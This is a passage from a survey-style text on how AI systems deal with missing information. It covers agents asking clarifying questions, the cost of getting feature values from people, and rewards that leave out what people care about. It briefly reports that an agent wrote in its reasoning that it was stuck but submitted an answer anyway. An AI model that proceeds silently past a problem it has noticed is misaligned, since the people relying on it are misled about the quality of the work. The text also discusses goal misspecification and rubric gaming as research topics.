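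Agents could not find most of the gaps from the instructions alone. When Trinh's team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description but no access to the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. It had to start work to discover that "quick" had no definition in the data. A system that asks all its questions at the beginning would miss such gaps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that benchmarks for long tasks generally don't vary the timing of clarifications, so they cannot show how much is lost when one arrives late.

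A model that notices it is missing information doesn't always ask for it. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort the agents' failures into types. In 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures of one type, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on a wrong assumption without any sign that they had detected a problem. Better detection would help the GPT models, but Claude also needed to act on the problems it had already detected.

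### Gaps that don't stop the work

Some gaps are harder to notice because the agent can finish the task without filling them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the restrictions (such as which files the agent must not open) in 48 tasks. They ran five models with each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and memory, for 20,160 runs in total.

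Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers could have helped, the researchers took every run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result when it had full information. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What the request lacked | Task completed | Completed within the rules | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
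| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent that hasn't been told its goal usually cannot finish the task, so it has a reason to ask. Agents that weren't told the restrictions completed as many tasks as before, but they broke a restriction in every run they completed. They seldom asked questions, so answers would have helped little. It seems fair to count these runs as failures, because an employer would still have to deal with the result if, say, the agent had opened a confidential file.

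How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With one harness, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. A company could therefore change how often its agents ask without replacing the model, though agents that ask more don't necessarily ask better questions.

An agent can also reach the correct result without noticing that it lacked information. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites, with first-person images as context. On ambiguous tasks, four models reached the correct final state in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent made its choice. Only three successes followed a helpful reply from the user. A test that scored only the final result would give the 69 guesses and the three informed choices the same score, so training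 on such scores would not reward an agent for asking.

### Choosing the question

The agents in HiL-Bench differed in how well they chose their questions. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly as many gaps as Claude Opus 4.6 (59% against 61%), but only 36% of its questions matched a gap, compared with 54% of Claude's. A colleague would have to read many more irrelevant questions from Gemini to supply about the same information.

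Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a model on this skill. They used writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields, such as planning a maths course for seven-year-olds. Each task included an objective, some background facts, a recommended procedure and a description of the required output. The model received only the objective and the facts. It could then ask a simulated user up to five questions. The simulated user was a second language model that also had the procedure and the output description. GPT-4o wrote the final text from the conversation, and another language model checked it against a list of requirements.

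The reward for a question was 1 if the simulated user would cite at least one hidden sentence in answering it, and 0 otherwise. This reward is much easier to calculate than how much a question improved the final text, and it gives the model feedback after every question. The scores below are the share of requirements that the final text met.

| Model asking the questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained with the reward | 0.65 |
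| GPT-4o, trained on real meeting transcripts | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, trained to imitate artificial conversations | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to imitate artificial conversations | 0.46 |

Because GPT-4o wrote every final text, the differences between the texts come from the questions the models asked. A small model trained on the reward asked more useful questions than a much stronger untrained model. Training on artificial conversations by imitation made both models slightly worse. These models are old, so the comparison between training methods is more informative than the scores. The experiment doesn't test whether a model notices that information is missing, since every task had something missing and the researchers told the models to ask.

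In a comparison of 30 pairs, three people preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. The judges were looking for questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, rather than questions that would obtain facts the user already has. One of the trained model's questions about the maths course began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". A teacher who had asked for help with a lesson plan might well reply that they wanted the model to work that out. The simulated user could answer because it had access to the recommended procedure.

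The training in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* also accounts for how a question affects the rest of the conversation. Before training, a strong language model that knew the missing details proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them, producing a branching set of possible conversations. The method scored each question on how much it revealed immediately and on how good the final answers were in the conversations that followed. It then trained the model to favour the questions that scored best at each point. When the score left out the quality of the final answers, the model still gathered information almost as quickly, but its final answers covered less of what the user wanted.

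Trinh's team rewarded relevant questions and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. A model with 32 billion parameters got better at finding gaps in its information and matching its questions to them. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. The team used only 30 test tasks in each field, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Using the reply

*Learning to Ask* trains its enriched model on replies, so the model learns how much weight to give them. A language model has to fit each reply into a conversation, which can go wrong even when the reply contains everything needed. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that accuracy fell by 39% when instructions arrived in fragments, as they do when a model asks for missing details one by one.

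Unnecessary questions can make an answer worse. In the VagueBench tests, one method asked questions about 56% of the complete requests, and its answers then covered less of what users wanted than the unchanged model's, scoring 0.48 instead of 0.58. The trained model's score on requests without a goal rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Part of that improvement must come from writing fuller answers, because its score rose by about as much on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, even though it rarely asked anything there.

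Few of these tests separately measure how well a model uses the replies. Huang, Chen and colleagues had the same model write every final text, and AM-Bench's estimates assume that an agent would use an answer as well as if it had the information from the start. *LHAW* (2026), another test of agents on incomplete tasks, reports the improvement per question, which depends on both how good the question was and how well the agent used the reply. To separate the two, researchers could give several models the same questions and replies and compare only their final answers.

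### Users who already have the answer

Nearly all the replies in these experiments came from language models playing users. These simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but they have the complete answer from the start. In VagueBench, the simulated user reveals a detail whenever a question matches it and never misremembers, loses patience or refuses. If a question matches nothing, it gives a reply such as "you decide for me". VagueBench says that its gains are probably an upper limit for this reason, and that real preferences may emerge or change during a conversation. For example, someone buying a laptop may have no budget in mind until a model asks for one, and may then name a figure that rules out every laptop they would like.

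Real people differ from simulated users even when both have the same instructions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and showed less genuine uncertainty, and agents succeeded more often with them. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

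Simulated users can make an agent look worse on some tasks and better on others than it is with real people, so we cannot correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on 18 shopping tasks. On tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with real people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with real people. Some of the rise from 0% to 31% may be chance, since the researchers ran each task only five times with simulated users. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English but only 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated user would not show.

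In some settings, simulated users are hard to tell from real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four people pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulator can write like a programmer without having a programmer's gaps in knowledge. Even the real people in the two customer studies worked from written instructions that told them what they wanted, so those studies can show how people pass on information they have, but not what happens when they never had the information.

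The stored answers also determine which questions count as good. Each gap in HiL-Bench has a single correct resolution, which the designers wrote in advance. If an agent asked whether the database had counted some patients twice, and the designers hadn't planted that problem, the reply would be "irrelevant question", and in training the agent would lose a tenth of a point. Huang and colleagues recognised that their reward likewise missed sensible questions about things outside the hidden text, so they also asked people to judge the questions.

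## What does asking people cost, and when is it worth it?

The simulated users and stored answers in these experiments cost almost nothing, but real people's time is expensive. For a clinic to use a new feature such as the scan, someone first has to suggest it. The clinic then has to scan some past patients, so that the model can learn what a result implies, as well as future patients. Each request also interrupts someone's other work.

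### Paying once and paying for every case

Asking people to suggest features can be cheap. At Flock's prices, a model with ten features would cost about $155 to build, with $35 going to the crowd's suggestions and $120 to filling in the values for 200 training examples. Each value costs about six cents, so the ten values for a new case would cost about 60 cents. After about 260 new cases, the designer would have spent more on using the model than on building it.

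A feature used in training therefore has to be collected for as long as the model is in use. As Saar-Tsechansky, Melville and Provost explain in *Active Feature-Value Acquisition*, a model trained with an important feature does significantly worse when that feature is missing, unless something else can predict its value very accurately. The model relied on that feature during training, so it learned less from weaker ones that could have partly replaced it.

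A designer can collect less information by using the original model for easy cases, as exploratory machine learning does, or by choosing each measurement based on the result of the last. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) describes data in which one feature indicates which of the others matters for a particular case. If there are ten others, a program that measures a fixed list of features needs all eleven for every case, but one that measures the indicator first needs only two.

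### The break-even rule

A question is worth asking when

expected fall in loss > price of the answer

with both sides in the same units, such as dollars. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ambiguous. Asking a doctor for one more fact raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 90% on those 200 and changes nothing for the other 800. An error costs $100 and an answer costs $8.

| Whom the clinic asks about | Errors avoided | Saving | Price of answers | Net gain |
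|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 patients | 60 | $6,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
| The 200 ambiguous patients | 60 | $6,000 | $1,600 | $4,400 |

An answer about an ambiguous patient saves $30 on average, and an answer about anyone else saves nothing. The average saving across all patients is only $6, so a clinic that looked only at that average would reject a question worth asking about the ambiguous patients. The clinic doesn't need to identify those patients perfectly, because it would break even if it had to ask about 750 patients to include all 200 ambiguous ones.

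The clinic also has to recover what it spent on training. If it had to pay $2,400 for answers about 300 past patients, it would recover the money after about 550 new patients.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule, which they credit to decision theory from the 1960s, to language-model agents. Their agent lists what the user might want and assigns each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it simulates the replies, estimates how much better its best action would be after hearing them, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result and stops asking when no result is above zero.

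This calculation accounts for the stakes, unlike a fixed confidence threshold. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same level of doubt justified more questions in the medical task. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question themselves and did not measure how much a question burdens a user.

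Under this rule, asking a single question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action. Suppose a test would move the probability of disease A from 60% to either 69% or 51%. The test would slightly reduce the clinic's uncertainty on average, but the best diagnosis would be A either way. A program that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty might still order the test.

### Estimating a value before paying for it

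In the clinic example we simply assumed that answers raise accuracy by 30 points. A learner has to estimate the improvement. Melville, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2005), in *Economical Active Feature-value Acquisition through Expected Utility Estimation*, worked on training data in which every case has a label but many feature values are missing, and each missing value has a price. Their program scores a gap in three steps:

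1. It predicts the missing value from the case's label and other features, giving a probability for each possibility.
2. It fills in each possible value in turn, retrains the model and measures the change in accuracy on the training data.
3. It averages these changes, weighted by the probabilities, and divides by the price.

expected utility = sum over possible values v of P(v) × (accuracy with v − current accuracy) / price

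The program buys the values with the highest scores, retrains the model and starts again. Suppose a past patient's scan has a 75% chance of being positive. A positive result would raise accuracy by 0.4 points and a negative one would leave it unchanged, so the expected gain is 0.3 points. The scan costs $8, so its score is 0.0375 points per dollar. A $2 blood test with an expected gain of 0.1 points scores 0.05, so the program buys it first. The scores rank the purchases but don't determine when to stop. Melville's team leaves that decision to the user.

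The calculation is slow because it retrains the model for every possible value of every gap. On one dataset, choosing each batch of purchases took more than six minutes. Scoring only a random sample of the gaps reduced this to under seven seconds without a significant loss of accuracy.

In the longer version of the work, Saar-Tsechansky's team found that accuracy was too coarse a measure, because one extra value seldom changes a predicted class, so they scored how much probability the model gave to the correct class. On eight datasets, their method made 4% to 19% fewer errors on average than a learner that bought values at random. On data about visits to an online toy shop, it reached 94% accuracy after buying fewer than 400 values, while random buying needed about 1,800.

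They also compared the method with an imaginary buyer who knew all the missing values and could check each purchase against the test data. The method achieved 36% to 62% of that buyer's improvement over random buying. A buyer who knew only the missing values had a significant advantage on only three of the eight datasets. The larger difficulty was judging from the training data whether a purchase had improved the model.

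To test unequal prices, the researchers added 18 columns of random values to a medical dataset with 18 features and gave each column a random price from 1 to 100. Buying the cheapest values first worked well when the cheap features were informative, but could do worse than random buying when many were useless. Choosing values by expected utility beat random buying under all five price lists.

These experiments include the cost of getting missing values for training cases, but not for future cases. The test cases had no gaps, so the accuracies apply to future cases only if someone supplies every value.

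### Real prices for medical tests

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is about the cost of using a model. One of its datasets covers patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and experts assigned a price to each test. Because the past records are complete, one program can rank the additional tests by how much each would have reduced the error for a given patient. A second program learns to predict that ranking from only the results available so far. For the glioma patients, it achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of all the tests.

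This avoids guessing the missing values during training, but someone must already have paid for every test on the past patients. The program uses price only to rule out tests that exceed the remaining budget. Among the rest, it picks the one with the greatest predicted benefit, even if another is nearly as good and far cheaper.

Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, subtracts the price from the score:

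score = expected information gain − λ × price

Here λ sets how much information a test must provide per dollar. The program stops when no test has a positive score. Bingham tried it on 202,971 hospital admissions with 21 possible conditions, using the prices that Medicare, the American public insurer, pays for tests. With a budget of $30 per admission, the program spent 6.6% of what all the tests would have cost. Its average F1 score was 0.18, which is too low for a reliable diagnostic tool.

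Many competing methods bought no tests once Bingham charged for them. This is sensible if no test is worth its price, but it can also happen because a program considers one test at a time. If two tests identify a disease only in combination, like the pair described earlier, each would have a negative score on its own, and the program would buy neither.

### Timing people's answers

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, measured how long people take to answer. They trained programs to sort documents by topic, and asked people to label documents and to judge whether particular words would help separate the topics. The programs already had these words as features, so the judgments about words could only help them approach the best achievable error with fewer labelled documents, not lower that error.

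The participants were six graduate students and two company employees, according to *InterActive Feature Selection*, a shorter first report on the study. They took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. They recognised 65% of the 20 most informative words for each task, whereas a program trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. One participant, who had no background in finance, often confused articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions, yet she picked out 14 of the 20 useful words for earnings.

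The researchers then replayed these judgements to a learning program. In each round, the program received one document's label and could show at most ten words. It gave ten times as much weight to the words that people had marked as useful. The table shows F1 scores.

| Task | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents | 22 documents and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
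| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Words helped in every task, but the table doesn't compare equal amounts of work. Judging ten words takes as long as labelling two documents. If five of the seven documents came with ten words each, the session would last about four minutes, enough time to label 17 documents. In four of the five tasks, labelling 22 documents, which takes just over five minutes, gave better results than labelling seven and judging words. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, a single news story in a collection of 67,000 documents, where labels alone achieved almost nothing. Judging words may take less time than this comparison assumes, because participants judged them one at a time and a list would probably be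 quicker.

Asking about words brought little further gain after about ten rounds, so a designer could ask only for labels from then on. The researchers left testing with live users to later work. In *Closing the Loop*, Settles (2011) built a system fast enough to ask people about both words and documents as they worked.

### When each answer has a different price

People can recognise a useful word in seconds, but explaining a judgement takes much longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge an item and about five minutes to talk through their reasons. Experts are also scarce. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) cites reports that software specialists produce 10 to 20 good labels an hour and may be available for only a few hours a week. Crowd workers are cheaper. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*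 (2026) reports that paying three of them to annotate one example costs about £0.41.

Answers can take people longer to give as work proceeds. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) reviews systems in which people correct the outlines that a program draws around objects in images. In one study, later rounds of correction took longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find.

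Asking for more answers can also add more work than it saves. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests models that predict facts a person can check, then use those facts to reach an answer. In one setting, a model saved 81.9% of the work when people checked up to three facts in each case it passed to them. When they checked every fact, the model could handle more cases, but the net saving fell to 74.5% because each check counted as work. The margins of error were large, at 7 and 12 points.

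An interruption costs more when several agents depend on the same person, because answering one can delay the others. If answering one agent's question takes $8 of a manager's time and delays a second agent by an hour, at a cost of $20, the answer costs $28 in total. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation with separate charges for interrupting the person, answering, delaying a task and searching existing records. An agent that finds the answer before the person gives it can withdraw its question and is charged only for the interruption.

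They prove that no rule applied to each agent separately can always be optimal, because the best question to answer depends on what else is waiting. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 artificial cases, it reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed.

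### The value of a feature nobody has thought of

All these calculations need a list of possible questions and some idea of the replies. A program cannot estimate in advance the benefit of a feature that nobody has thought of, because it has no values to predict and no model that uses them. The economist Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, distinguishes learning which known possibility is true from becoming aware of a new possibility. He proves that the values of the two add up to a constant, apart from effects of scale, so information is worth less when awareness is worth more. A clinic that had never considered the scan might therefore calculate that further tests were worth little.

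The clinic can still calculate the most a new feature could save among its 200 ambiguous patients, which is $8,000, the cost of the 80 errors in that group. The actual saving may be zero if the errors are due to chance. The calculation also depends on correct labels. At a clinic where the staff wrote "A" for everyone, the calculated limit would be zero.

Past experience can provide a rough estimate of what a new suggestion is worth. If one in ten earlier suggestions had proved as useful as the one in our example, a new one would be worth an average of $440 per 1,000 patients. Testing it on 300 past patients for $2,400 would pay off after about 5,500 new patients. But this average is the same for every suggestion, however promising.

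## What happens when a system's goal leaves out something people care about?

In the examples so far, a missing feature made predictions less accurate. But some systems also act, for instance by moving a robot arm, ranking posts or writing answers. Their designers have to define a good result, and that definition can also leave out a feature. This kind of omission is harder to detect. The clinic can see that its model gets 40% of diagnoses wrong, because it can compare the model's predictions with diagnoses that come from outside the model. A system with an incomplete goal can keep scoring better on that goal while something the goal leaves out gets worse.

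### Goals as weighted sums

A reward function turns each outcome into a number, and the system tries to make that number as high as possible. The simplest kind multiplies each feature of the outcome by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk. The direct path passes over a laptop and takes 8 seconds, and a detour takes 10. If time is the only feature and its weight is −1, the direct path scores −8 and the detour −10, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. If the designer adds a feature for passing over the laptop, with a weight of −5, the direct path scores −13 and the robot takes the detour. Leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

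### When improvement turns into loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a machine's goal includes only some of them. The attributes all draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the goal.

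Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the machine raises the first two to 5, the other two fall to 5, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. But the machine keeps going, and when revenue and engagement reach 7, diversity and well-being are down to 1 and the total is back to 16. It stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, with the total at about 14.1. The machine's own score, which counts only revenue and engagement, rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1.

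The loss is limited here because pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. The loss becomes unlimited if every further cut to something the goal leaves out allows a little more of something it includes. Suppose a simpler site has only revenue *r* and well-being *w*, with the constraint 2^*r* + 2^*w* ≤ 64, and its goal includes only revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
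|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.91 | 7.91 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5.9 | 2.10 | 8.00 |
| 5.99 | −1.18 | 4.81 |
| 5.999 | −4.50 | 1.50 |
| 5.9999 | −7.82 | −1.82 |

Revenue can never reach 6, but the machine can always get closer by lowering well-being further. Each of the last three steps lowers well-being by about 3.3 points and adds a tenth as much revenue as the step before.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower one slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in its goal. They also prove that the total value must eventually fall below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

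- For any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The result holds whichever attributes the designers choose and however they weight them, as long as they omit at least one. The first condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns.

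The theorem describes a machine that keeps optimising forever, and a real one may stop while it is still doing good. The model also leaves out attributes that support each other. If a happier community brought in more revenue, a machine optimising for revenue might protect well-being even if its goal left well-being out.

### Updating the goal as the world changes

One remedy is to make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on its goal is a real gain. This is difficult because the designer would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

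The other remedy is interaction, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either changes the goal or switches the machine off. This doesn't help in the worst case, because a machine could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its goal requires.

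The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the extra value gained per unit of resources. In the four-attribute example, an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' goal was the right one at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the machine. If the checks are frequent enough, the total value rises from each check to the next.

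This remedy requires the person to know all the attributes, including the omitted ones, and how much each matters at that moment. It addresses goals that omit attributes for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring well-being. Designers who had never thought of well-being could check the site every day and still not add it to the goal.

### Corrections that a robot cannot explain

People sometimes reveal an omitted concern by correcting the robot. Suppose the robot's features are the length of its path, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop. It tilts the cup, and a person grabs the arm to turn the cup upright. A standard learning program treats the correction as evidence about how to weight these features, so it changes a weight, perhaps the one for height, and the robot starts moving at the wrong height as well.

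Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain what the person did. They start from a common model of human choice:

probability of a movement ∝ exp(−β × cost of the movement)

With β at 2, a movement whose reward is one unit lower is only 14% as likely, and with β at zero, people choose at random. Most programs fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights. If β comes out low for every weighting, the robot may lack the feature that the person cares about. For a push, the program compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A lot of apparently wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

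The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right explanation. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which the robot had no feature for, the robot's confidence was low for every weighting of its features.

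The check failed in two other cases. In the first, the robot started from a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot therefore assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation, which used a feature it already had in place of the missing one. In the second, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot did have that feature. Its formula favored dropping to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained, although all 12 together pointed to the right feature.

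In a further study, 12 people physically corrected the robot as it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β instead of fixing it brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what the researchers had told people to teach. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Estimating β only made the robot learn less from unexplained pushes. This kept it from learning a false preference about height, but did not teach it to hold the cup upright.

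A more flexible set of features makes a missing feature harder to detect, since some weighting of the existing ones will explain almost any single push. The robot then needs many varied corrections to rule out every weighting. Low confidence can also mean that the model of human choice is wrong, and the method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature.

### Demonstrating the missing feature

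When a robot detects a correction it can't explain, it can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that requests "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. To teach it about distance from the laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions. The person doesn't need to name the feature or write a formula for it.

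A neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1. Each position in a trace should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, therefore supplies 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. The program also trains the network to give all starting points similar values and all end points similar values. It then adds the new feature to the reward and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

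The researchers compared this with a method that learns the whole reward from demonstrations of the task. In each of three tasks, the robot lacked one relevant feature. Regardless of the number of examples, its learned reward was closer to the true one with feature traces than with demonstrations, even though each demonstration contained more positions than a trace. A demonstration has to show both what matters and how much it matters relative to everything else, whereas a trace concerns only one feature.

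They then asked 12 people with technical backgrounds to teach three features in a simulator, using ten traces each. The features learned from these traces had errors much closer to those of an expert teacher than to those of an untrained network. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but 12 people are too few to rule out a real gap. Rewards built from these features also beat the demonstration method, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

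However, the researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them what one looked like. The study therefore tests whether people can demonstrate a known concern, not whether they can work out what is missing. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract concern such as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn all their features this way before they start work.

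The robot also already had the raw information it needed. Its 27 inputs included the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and the network used these to compute a distance from the laptop. In this respect the new feature resembles a column computed from existing columns. A trace could not have taught the robot to avoid a laptop that its sensors didn't detect. Even with the right inputs, the network picked up misleading patterns when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which required someone to know which kind mattered.

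### Learning of a new variable from an expert

In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) consider a program that cannot observe a variable until someone tells it that the variable exists. For example, the program prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful.

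In their design, the expert stays silent until the program's recent choices fall short of the best ones by more than a set tolerance. The expert then names a better choice for the last case. The program assumes that this advice applies to every case with the same record. Suppose the expert later recommends the drug for one patient and opposes it for another with an identical record. Because the advice conflicts, the program asks the expert for a variable that differs between the two patients. The expert names one, such as the gene, and doesn't have to list all the others.

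The program can discover omissions from its goal in the same way. Identical records with different labels are the clearest sign of a missing feature, so if two outcomes have identical records but different rewards, the program asks the expert what else affects the reward. The expert might answer "side effects".

The program has no values of the new variable for past cases, so it discards those records but keeps the probabilities it learned from them as a starting point. Innes and Lascarides prove that its average shortfall eventually drops to the expert's tolerance or below, however little it knew at the start. They tested it on randomly generated problems with up to 36 variables, where it began with one action and one outcome. Over 5,000 trials, it reached optimal behaviour faster than a version that started from scratch after each discovery. Their *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes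 with Unawareness* (2019) applies the approach to sequences of decisions.

With a more tolerant expert, the program learned more slowly and ended up making worse choices. The expert stopped intervening once the program performed well enough, and so never mentioned the last few useful actions. A human supervisor who speaks up only about poor results could also leave useful actions unmentioned.

The guarantee depends on an expert who knows every relevant variable and never makes a mistake. In the experiments, this expert was a program with access to the true problem. The method also treats the reward as an exact function of the outcome. If rewards varied by chance, the system could ask for a variable that doesn't exist.

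### Language models trained on lists of criteria

Developers face the same problem when they train language models to write long answers that no program can check. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second language model marks which criteria each answer meets, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is another weighted sum:

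reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight available

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer still gets full marks if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility, and it gets no extra credit for the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

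Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for missing criteria during training. For each prompt, another language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. The system merges duplicates, adds the remaining criteria (usually about eight) to the rubric, and calculates the reward from the longer list. Like Flock, OnlineRubrics uses comparisons to bring out features that a single example might not suggest, but a language model does the comparing.

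The researchers also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can distort a training step:

distance between the true and actual steps ≤ G × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights)

Here G depends on how much the model's answers change when its parameters change. If a rubric omits two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, finding the one with weight 3 reduces the limit by 60%. This assumes that the true reward is also a weighted sum and that people really want the new criterion.

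Rezaei's team trained Qwen-2.5-7B on everyday prompts with human-written rubrics, then added criteria in several ways. The table shows the percentage of the time a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model on two public tests. The middle column adjusts for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
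| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's model | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria from comparisons helped most on all three measures. But the largest gain, from 46.4% to 55.0%, shrank to 2.4 points after the adjustment for length, and human-written rubrics alone brought no gain on that measure. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from longer answers. In a separate run on science and maths prompts, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a difference of about four questions.

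Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality and organisation. Some addressed gaming directly, such as one that rewarded answers for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration". A language model proposed the new criteria, nobody asked people whether they wanted them, and other language models judged most of the results.

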